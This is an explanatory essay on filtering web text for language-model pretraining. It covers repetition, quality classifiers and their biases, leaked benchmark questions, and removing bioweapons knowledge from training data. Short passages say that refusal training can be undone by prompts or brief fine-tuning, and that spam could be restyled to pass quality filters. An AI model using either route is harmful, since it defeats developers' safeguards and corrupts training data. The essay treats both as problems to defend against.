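Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of web text and wants to train on 8 trillion. A classifier ranks the pages, and the developer divides them into 20 quality tiers of 0.75 trillion tokens each. These numbers are close to those for Beam's English web text. If the developer keeps the top nine tiers, 6.75 trillion tokens remain, and the model goes through them 1.2 times. If the developer keeps only the top three, the text is better on average, but only 2.25 trillion tokens remain, and the model goes through them 3.6 times.

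Whether strict filtering is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from repeated text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. Further passes helped less and less, and those beyond about 16 added little.

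They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens the model sees, so repeats are nearly as good as fresh text. When R is very large, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), or 16 times the unique tokens. Applied to the example, the formula gives:

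| Tiers kept | Unique tokens (trillions) | Passes | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.00 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 6.75 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

By this estimate, a developer loses about 6% of the data by keeping three tiers instead of nine, and almost a quarter by keeping only one. The 6% loss is acceptable if the top three tiers are clearly better.

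Newer measurements show a lower value for repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text to find how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. On the second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The value then fell quickly for models that had little text for their size. Repeated tokens were worth nothing on average after eight passes with 5 training tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 with 300 tokens per parameter.

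Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter and at about ten for models with 300. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gives a figure of around 25. One reason for the difference is that the formula never gives a repeated token a value below zero, although repetition can do harm. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that allowed the comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed that their formula underestimated the loss of models that got worse midway through training, such as those that made 44 passes.

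Chai and Xiong found that, over four passes through a billion tokens, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for a model with a billion parameters. With those values, the top three tiers in the example would be worth 6.9 or 5.6 trillion fresh tokens instead of 7.5 trillion. The higher figure is probably closer for a production model, which is usually trained on far more text per parameter than either of theirs.

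The number of parameters matters because larger models need more unique text to avoid the harm from repetition. Compared with an equally long run on fresh text, the extra loss in Chai and Xiong's main experiments rose almost in proportion to

z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R now counts all passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. This helps to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition worse. With a fixed amount of text, they do. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the developer collects more text as the model grows, the best number barely changes.

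### Why small tests can favour strict filters

Repetition can also make tests of a filter on small models misleading. If the developer in the example runs a test on 80 billion tokens, a hundredth of the full run, the top three tiers contain far more text than the test needs. The small model never trains on the same page twice, so the test shows the benefits of the strict cut without the harm from repetition. In the full run, the model would train on each page 3.6 times.

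*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as an overlooked reason why small experiments on mixing data sources fail to predict what works at full size. The remedy is to shrink the data along with the run. In the example, the developer would cut the top three tiers from 2.25 trillion tokens to 22.5 billion, so that the test also makes 3.6 passes over them. Reflection did this for every model on its ladder and calls the procedure data-limited subsampling.

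The best filter may depend on the ratio of available text to training tokens, which published comparisons don't always take into account. FLUX, for example, had 50 billion tokens left after filtering a single snapshot, for a training run of 60 billion. A developer with a hundred snapshots could filter much more strictly.

### How the best cut changes with compute

A longer training run has to repeat the best pages more often, which should favour keeping more text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They compared a model trained on 128 million image-caption pairs with one trained on only the best 10% of them. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. The model trained on all the pairs overtook it after about 450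 million examples, when the other model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

Few language models are trained on the same text 35 times, and CLIP models learn differently, by comparing the examples in a batch with one another. The crossover point is therefore weak evidence about web text for language models. However, Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar trend in language models even when no page appeared twice. With 10²⁰ operations of training compute, keeping the top 3% worked best. They project that the top 30% would be best at 10²³ operations, ten times the compute of their largest runs. Since repetition cannot explain this trend, larger models presumably benefit more from variety or are harmed less by mediocre pages.

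Nait Saada and colleagues, in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), tested different cuts on models of several sizes and saw no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs. They suspect that extrapolation explains the difference. The projection becomes implausible when extended much further. Under a power law through 3% at 10²⁰ operations and 30% at 10²³, Reflection would keep nearly all the text for Beam, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

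Reflection's own tests show the same trend, but with a shallower slope. The company kept the top N of 20 tiers, sampled evenly from them and repeated them as often as needed to fill the run. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, while keeping the top six worked best at the largest scales tested. More repetition is unlikely to explain this difference either, because data-limited subsampling keeps the number of passes about the same at every size.

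For the final run, Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web text that had passed its rules. No experiment had shown nine to be best, but the final run was much longer than any test run, so the company erred on the side of keeping more. This seems a sensible guess, because the best number of tiers to keep had already doubled over the range of run lengths tested. Nobody outside Reflection can tell whether seven or twelve would have been better, and Reflection may not know either.

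### Training on everything

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that the best cutoff will keep loosening until it is best not to filter at all. The researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the tokens, while the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version and compared the lowest losses.

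The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. This reversal required models with at least 330 million parameters and many passes over the data, and larger models reached it sooner. With most of the filters, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever reaching it.

Most of this advantage could come from the small size of the DCLM version, which contained only about 14 million tokens. A run of 10 billion tokens would go through it about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the unfiltered sample. At 700 passes, almost any additional text should help, so the comparison alone does not show that the discarded pages are worth much.

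Mohri and colleagues also tested that point more directly by shuffling the words on additional web pages and mixing those pages into the unfiltered sample. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without the shuffled pages, as long as they didn't outnumber the normal ones by too much. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without becoming worse at ordinary sentences. When the researchers added strings of random letters, which contain nothing to learn, the larger models came close to their normal performance.

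For developers, the forecast matters more than the small experiments. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, this time against only one filter, the RefinedWeb rules. From the results, they estimated that with a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations, around 300,000 times the compute of Beam's pretraining run. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, filtering will remain worthwhile for some time.

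The forecast also assumes that a developer cares only about the lowest loss for a given collection of text. A developer with a fixed budget instead wants the best model for that budget, and in these experiments filtered text was better at low and moderate compute.

### From a cut-off to graded repetition

The simplest way to use quality scores is to set a hard threshold and keep only the pages that score above it. The DCLM developers used one to select about 3.8 trillion tokens from the pool of 240 trillion. This method gives every page it keeps the same weight and discards pages just below the threshold, even if they are nearly identical to pages just above it. Good text that the classifier wrongly scores below the threshold is also left out of the training data.

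OpenAI softened the threshold for GPT-3 by adding chance. For each page with a score s between 0 and 1, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. With the setting that OpenAI chose, the probability of keeping a page was

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

The rule kept every page with a score of 1, about 42% of pages that scored 0.9, 2.6% of those that scored 0.5, and 1 in 512 of those that scored 0. Most of the selected text therefore scored highly, but it included some pages unlike the reference set. The drawback is that the rule also kept some junk and dropped more than half of the pages that scored 0.9.

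Developers of newer models use quality scores to set how often each page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls this quality-aware upsampling. The model's developers first removed duplicates thoroughly, so that any repetition in the final data would be deliberate. They then sorted the remaining 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave them 480 groups of pages to weight separately.

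For each topic, the Olmo 3 team drew a curve of the number of copies against quality percentile. The curves rise towards the best pages, whereas a hard threshold would be a step from zero to one. In one example, the worst 40% of pages get zero copies and the best 5% get seven. The area under the curve is the average number of copies, so it determines how much text the topic contributes.

The length of the run, the topic's share of the mixture and a limit of seven appearances per page determined the shape of each curve. The first two fixed the area under it, and the developers found the limit by experiment. To choose the shares, they trained 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of topics, the same kind of search that Zhuang and colleagues used to weight their quality scores. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software text than the web does.

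Repeating higher-quality text more often can work better than applying a hard quality threshold, even when a developer has more text than the run needs. A developer selecting 250 billion tokens from a trillion could use a threshold to keep one copy of the best quarter. The Olmo 3 developers got better results by taking several copies of the best 5% and filling the rest with single copies of other good pages. This reduced variety but gave the model more exposure to the best text.

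In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of copies of individual documents according to quality. When they needed only billions of tokens from a collection of trillions, the best strategy was to take the highest-scoring documents once each, because a second copy of an excellent page would displace another page that was almost as good.

Reflection adopted the Olmo 3 approach for Beam but repeated pages much less. It compared several schedules, all with nine tiers, and chose one in which the best pages appear about twice and the number of copies falls exponentially as quality drops. This schedule was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling evenly from the same tiers. That gain is about twice the 5% that Reflection treats as noise, but much smaller than the gain from replacing DCLM's classifier.

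Beam's limit of two copies looks cautious next to the measurements from Chai and Xiong. Their formula for the point at which repeated tokens lose half their value is

passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. For Beam, this gives about 7 passes if N includes all of its parameters and about 14 if it includes only those that are active for any one token. Chai and Xiong didn't test models of Beam's type or anywhere near its size, so either figure is a rough guide at best.

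They also found that, with the total number of repeated tokens held constant, concentrating the repeats on fewer documents raised the loss. Reflection and the Olmo 3 developers have to weigh this, because graded repetition concentrates repeats in the same way. It helps only if the classifier is good enough for the favoured pages to make up the difference. Going through one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next also raised the loss, by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large amount, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

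A schedule can also use several ratings of a page instead of a single score. Alibaba's *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a model small enough to run on a phone. The developers labelled each document by domain, quality, density of knowledge, difficulty and style, and gave every combination its own weight in each of four training stages. To search the many possible mixtures, they trained models briefly on some of them and blended those models to estimate how the mixtures in between would perform. They then trained directly on the most promising mixtures before choosing one. They tuned all the weights together because the best share for a subject depends on which of its documents the model sees. For example, the right amount of maths may change if the maths documents become harder.

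## What a quality score measures and what it discards

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper by Apple researchers, found that stricter quality filters improved benchmark scores but often made models worse at predicting the reference set used to train the classifier. Developers usually expect such a classifier to find web pages that resemble the reference set, in which case stricter filtering should make models better at predicting it.

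### Better benchmarks, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with different reference sets and cut-offs. Every filter left enough text to train without repeating a page, so repetition cannot explain the results. Stricter cut-offs generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But when the reference set was mathematical web pages, the strictest cut-offs lowered accuracy, presumably because the remaining text was too specialised.

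The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference set used to build its filter. As the filter became stricter, the loss usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers) and KnowledgePile (web pages rich in facts), some strict filters resulted in a higher loss than no filter. The loss fell steadily only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

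The cause is the score formula, which favours types of page that are rare on the web, even if they make up only a modest part of the reference set. In this invented example, the web has three types of page:

| Type of page | Reference set | Unfiltered web | Best 25% of web | Best 5% of web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 30% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Explanatory articles | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
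| News | 20% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlap with reference set | 100% | 45% | 70% | 30% |

The overlap is the sum, across all types, of the smaller of each type's shares in the two collections. Keeping the highest-scoring 25% removes the news and brings the mix closer to the reference set. Keeping only the highest-scoring 5% also removes the articles, which make up half of the reference set, so the result resembles the reference set less than the unfiltered web does.

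To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth raised its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. The classifier therefore filters the reference set as well as the web, and the part it scores highest happens to be more useful for the benchmark.

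A method called CRISP matches the reference set more closely than the classifier does. It sorts web pages into thousands of clusters and samples from each in proportion to its share of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca well but did worse on the benchmark than models trained on the classifier's selection. Closer matching helped on the benchmark only when the benchmark itself was used as the reference set.

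Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set itself. Real reference sets are too small to train on, so they built a large one from the 20% of web text that scored highest on a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference set. They then trained a second classifier with that 20% as its reference set and kept the top 1% of web text. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. However, both collections are filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It gives little evidence about whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of text that people had chosen or written.

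The first version of the paper, from October 2025, was called *The Data-Quality Illusion* and stressed doubts that these scores capture a meaningful notion of quality. The version for the 2026 ICML conference still argues that the score is a poor measure of quality, but it features the 53.8% result prominently and recommends classifiers for removing bad text at scale.

### A test with shuffled text

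The researchers' doubts rest partly on a test of what "cleaner" text should do for a model. They call one collection better conditioned than another if

L(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ L(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

where L is the loss. With perfect training this could hardly happen, because nothing would prepare a model for dirty text better than dirty text. Real training is imperfect, and noise can slow it down so much that a model learns more from clean examples.

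Nait Saada and colleagues first tried this on several versions of a web corpus, each with a different share of documents whose tokens they had shuffled into random order. Models trained on a version with less shuffling generally did better, even when tested on a version with more shuffling. The main exception was the model trained on no shuffled text. The pattern held for models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though it weakened with longer training.

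They then repeated the test on web pages they had ranked with the OpenOrca classifier, and the pattern disappeared. Training on pages with middling scores gave better results than training on the top 5% or the bottom 30%, even when the test text came from those groups. The researchers suggest that the middling pages may be more varied.

This is a demanding standard for quality, because a textbook can be more useful than a page of adverts without helping a model to predict adverts. The score can still have value despite the failure, but the failure suggests that high-scoring pages differ from the rest largely in style and subject, whereas shuffled pages differ from normal ones only in being damaged.

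### Length, layout and tone

OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Changing the mix of lengths in OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the web examples to those in the reference set. A developer could easily miss this bias, since short answers might also be good ones.

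Classifiers that learn from an LLM judge avoid this problem, but they can also reward style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping every fact, adding nothing new and staying within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

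After the pages were rewritten, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale from 0 to 5, and the other two classifiers' scores rose by more. A chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite gave it a heading and referred to the reviewer as "a user". The score barely changed for a lesson on binary code that had started at 4.17.

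The paper's abstract reports that FineWeb-Edu's decision flipped from reject to accept for about 7% of pages. The body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu at the usual cut-off of 3, and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. At a cut-off of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still passed.

Some of this increase is intended, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt awards points for coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, and a rewrite can improve both. A jump of more than two points for a tea review is harder to defend. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the judge. They asked master's students to grade 100 pages with the same prompt, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so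 the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

Somebody who wants to get propaganda or spam into training data could rewrite it in a style the quality filter accepts. Rewriting a page takes little effort, and developers cannot read everything that passes the filter. The filter also rejects pages that it would have accepted if the same facts had been written in a different style. Developers who rewrite web text with a model usually do so after filtering, so they lose these pages before the model can rewrite them.

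News can also score badly. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* describes a classifier trained on the same sources as DCLM's. Many of the pages it scored at 0% were well written and resembled news articles, such as a round-up of companies' donations during the Covid pandemic. Some of the pages it scored at 100% were gibberish.

The researchers think the low scores come from the lack of news in the reference set. They attribute the gibberish's high scores to the code and maths in OpenHermes. A fastText model can associate mathematical symbols with good text, but it cannot detect whether a string of them means anything. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. They were also promoting a rival method and looked only at the extremes, so their examples don't show how much news DCLM loses.

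### Technical text and rare subjects

Hand-written rules can discard more good text than classifiers do. The standard MassiveWeb rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Beam's maths, code and science web pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, that is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's pretraining mixture. Reflection had already judged these pages worth keeping, so the figure measures how far the standard rules differ from Reflection's own filters. Even if much of that text were mediocre, a developer who wants a model to write code would lose a lot of good text by applying the standard rules.

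*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* found a similar pattern in a small experiment that trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on Dolma, an open corpus that includes code and academic papers. Without further filtering, the model scored 13.2 on symbolic problems such as arithmetic, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Filtering with a fastText classifier that used books and Wikipedia as its reference set lowered the score to 11.9. Using a perplexity filter instead, which drops the pages that are most or least predictable to a small language model, lowered it to 7.9. Both filters raised the average over all subjects. The scores are too low for the exact differences to mean much, but filters that select typical prose could plausibly have removed formulas and code.

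Classifiers also change the mix of subjects. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subjects, science was among those with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores, and a cut-off of 3 or 4 left some subjects heavily overrepresented. That is reasonable for a filter meant to select educational pages, but less so if the developer also wants the training data to cover subjects schools don't teach.

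The change in the mix of topics and formats may account for most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles, and identified which ones FineWeb-Edu favours. Using that mix without the quality filter retained up to 84% of the performance gain. The classifier's scoring of individual pages would then account for as little as a sixth of the benefit.

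### Whose writing scores low

A filter that favours certain subjects and styles also favours the people who write about those subjects in those styles. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by rebuilding GPT-3's classifier and scoring articles from US high school newspapers. The classifier was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary awards.

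In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million descriptions that website owners had written about themselves and extracted the owners' interests, social roles and locations. They then ran ten quality and language filters on the websites. Some of the quality classifiers acted like topic filters, and the tools for identifying English missed some English text from certain parts of the world.

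Both studies examined filters that came before DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. GPT-3's reference set consisted of books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer classifiers learn from different examples, so the studies' numbers do not apply to them, but the same mechanism could. DCLM takes half of its reference set from a Reddit forum, and FineWeb-Edu's higher scores for an encyclopaedic tone probably favour people who learned to write that way at school or at work.

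The newer studies mostly compare topics and formats rather than authors. The closest test of a current classifier is by Sabolčec and colleagues, who used questions about everyday life in different countries. A model can do well on such questions even if outsiders wrote most of its training text about a country. Scoring the same school newspapers with DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and a recent LLM judge would be a more direct test, and inexpensive.

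Filters without a reference set can also drop writing that makes up a small share of the corpus. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* describes a filter that removes documents whose words are unusually common or rare in the corpus. In a test that added Chinese pages to an English corpus, the filter flagged nearly all the Chinese pages when they equaled 1% of the English corpus. When they exceeded 20%, it flagged about a tenth of them, the same share as for random pages. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a model cannot learn much Chinese from the smaller amount. It also acknowledges that such a filter can discard valuable rare material, such as a technical paper full of unusual terms.

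### Leaked test questions

Many benchmark questions have ended up on the public web, often with their answers. If a classifier gives high scores to text that looks like a test, filtering will make these leaks a larger share of the training data. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of French and English models from the research institute Inria, measured how highly classifiers rank such text.

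Godey and colleagues took 35 questions with solutions from the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (advanced science). They added each one as a separate document to 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the test items highly, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on an LLM's judgements of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

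A developer who keeps only the top 5% of pages by DCLM score would therefore make leaked items about 20 times as common in the training data. That estimate depends on the leaked items looking like the researchers' clean documents, but on a real website a question may be surrounded by menus and adverts. The experiment also had no comparison group of ordinary exam questions. It shows that DCLM gives high scores to short questions with worked answers, such as benchmark items, which is unsurprising given its reference set.

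Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two open models for MMLU questions. They found exact matches for 1% of the questions in OLMo 1's data and 24% in OLMo 2's, which included text selected by the DCLM classifier. One source was an educational website that had published much of the test's electrical engineering section. The two collections differ in other ways, so the classifier may be responsible for only part of the increase. Some matches are false alarms, because phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" are common.

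It is unclear how much these leaks raised OLMo 2's scores. Its 7-billion-parameter version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate on the matched questions than on the others, but the gap was also 6.2 points for one of the Gaperon models and 6.4 for EuroLLM, which had different training data. The matched questions may simply be easier, or all of these models may have been trained on them.

Training on a benchmark's source material can also raise a model's score. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, takes many of its passages from the how-to website WikiHow and the rest from video captions. Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored 77.7% on the WikiHow passages and 63.2% on the captions, while the smallest Gaperon model scored 53.8% and 48.8%. A filter that favours how-to pages could raise HellaSwag scores even if it let through no test items. But the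 Gaperon model also scored lower on the captions, so familiarity with WikiHow cannot explain the whole difference.

Developers have little incentive to remove leaked test items from their training data if their competitors might not. Godey and colleagues considered removing them but decided against it, because others would compare their models with models whose developers had not removed them thoroughly or had not disclosed their data.

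### Whether likeness to benchmarks is a fault

A developer could reply that text resembling a benchmark is what the model needs, because people use language models to answer questions and explain things, and benchmarks are meant to measure how well they do it. On this view, a classifier that selects clear explanations with correct answers works as intended, and higher benchmark scores are evidence of that. *Organize the Web* found that FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats resembles the one that works best for MMLU. A developer who wants a knowledgeable model might be happy with that mix even if they never advertised the model's MMLU score.

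Leaked test material is unlikely to explain most of the gains from filtering. The filter that Mizrahi and colleagues built for one group of benchmarks also helped with others, and Messmer and colleagues still saw a benefit from filtering after deleting pages that overlapped with the tests.

Familiarity with a test's format is harder to rule out. Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training some Gaperon models on a mix that was about half benchmark test items. Scores rose both on those benchmarks and on others left out of the mix, while the models' ordinary writing got somewhat worse. Some of the gain on the unseen benchmarks presumably came from practice with multiple-choice questions, so an improvement on one benchmark after filtering training data for another does not prove that a model has become more useful.

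By contrast, the main Gaperon models, which had less test-like training data, scored lower on benchmarks than most comparable models, but an LLM judge tended to prefer their continuations of ordinary French and English texts. Godey and colleagues attribute this mainly to filtering for general quality instead of educational value, but their pilot study casts some doubt on that explanation. After 50 billion tokens, models trained on the tenth of pages their classifier rated highest did about as well on five benchmarks as models trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the team then used both sources. They also say that their software or their schedule for adding instruction data may have held the models back.

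Several kinds of evidence could distinguish useful knowledge from practice at taking tests. Questions written after the web pages were collected could not have leaked into the training data, but a model might still benefit from familiarity with the format. Testing the same knowledge in another form would help reduce that advantage. A model could write an explanation or use a fact partway through a longer task, and people who don't know which filter produced which model could grade the results.

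It would probably be most informative to compare models after post-training, which teaches them all to answer questions. A developer could train one model on text chosen by a filter that favours test-like text and another on text chosen by a general filter, then give both the same post-training. If the first model's lead disappeared, the filter had mostly taught it a format it would have learned anyway. If the lead persisted on the work people bring to these models, the developers who favour test-like text would be right. This experiment would need larger, more expensive models than the usual ablation, because very small models gain too little from post-training for a useful comparison.

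## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Quality filters change the mix of subjects in a model's training data as a side effect, but developers can also remove a subject on purpose. They train a classifier to recognise text about biological weapons or cyberattacks, for example, and delete the documents it flags so that the model learns as little as possible about the subject.

More commonly, developers leave dangerous material in the training data and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, and people can often extract it with a cleverly worded prompt. If the weights are public, people can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid earlier safeguards. They tested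 whether a model trained without the material would be harder to misuse.

### Screening in two stages

Text about bioweapons is rare, so running even a small neural network over every document would waste most of the compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore began with a list of 6,178 specialist terms. A language model extracted candidates from about 15,000 scientific papers on subjects close to bioweapons research, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. They then ran a simple text search over 410 million web documents and sent any document with at least two of the terms to the second stage. The other 92% stayed in the training data without further checks.

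In tests, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Pages about vaccines or hospital laboratories presumably use many of the same words.

The second stage was a classifier built on ModernBERT, a neural network that processes words in context. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including the papers, general biology articles and web pages that a language model had judged. Few web pages look like scientific papers, so the researchers also had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scored long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk exceeded a threshold.

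O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they would rather lose harmless text than miss relevant text. Of the documents for the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.4%, and the classifier removed 5.0% at this threshold and 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

On the main web corpus, the word list alone removed 8.4% of documents, or about 35 million. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut this to 0.9%, or about 4 million. If the classifier was roughly right at that threshold, a developer who used only the list would lose some 30 million harmless documents, eight in nine of those removed, probably mostly about biology and medicine.

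Building and running both stages took less than 1% as much compute as training the model. About half of that was used to generate examples for the classifier, which a developer would have to do only once.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filters. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that three language models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they did not present the options side by side, and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

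| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with classifier added in last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance. They scored higher with the options shown, perhaps by eliminating implausible ones. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and results on three other general tests were mixed. Tests this broad could miss a loss of knowledge in a narrow field close to the filtered topic.

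*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. By the same calculation, the filters in the table removed 42–50% on multiple choice. The unfiltered Anthropic model had little knowledge of the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model.

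Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge at the filtering threshold they chose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance dropped most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

They also compared six ways of detecting the material, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and required far less compute, so the researchers used it to scan the corpus. Adding Sonnet as a second step slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, when it should have lowered it, possibly because Claude had written all the documents in the F1 test as answers to exam questions, and real web pages are different. Evaluating a filter therefore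 requires training a model on the filtered text, even if the filter has a high F1 score on synthetic documents.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long article about farming contains one paragraph about disease, a document filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small for a useful test of dangerous capabilities.

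Labelling single tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used the tool only on a sample and trained a small classifier on its labels, as developers do with an LLM judge.

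In one version of the experiment, the researchers left the flagged tokens out of the training loss, so the tokens stayed in the model's input but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder, which removed them from the input.

They measured the effect much as Reflection measured compute efficiency, but they wanted a low value. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering affected larger models more.

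The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the difference. The filter stops a model from learning to predict medical words, which is what this test measures. The figure also seems to rely on extrapolation, because the largest model took only about 900 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

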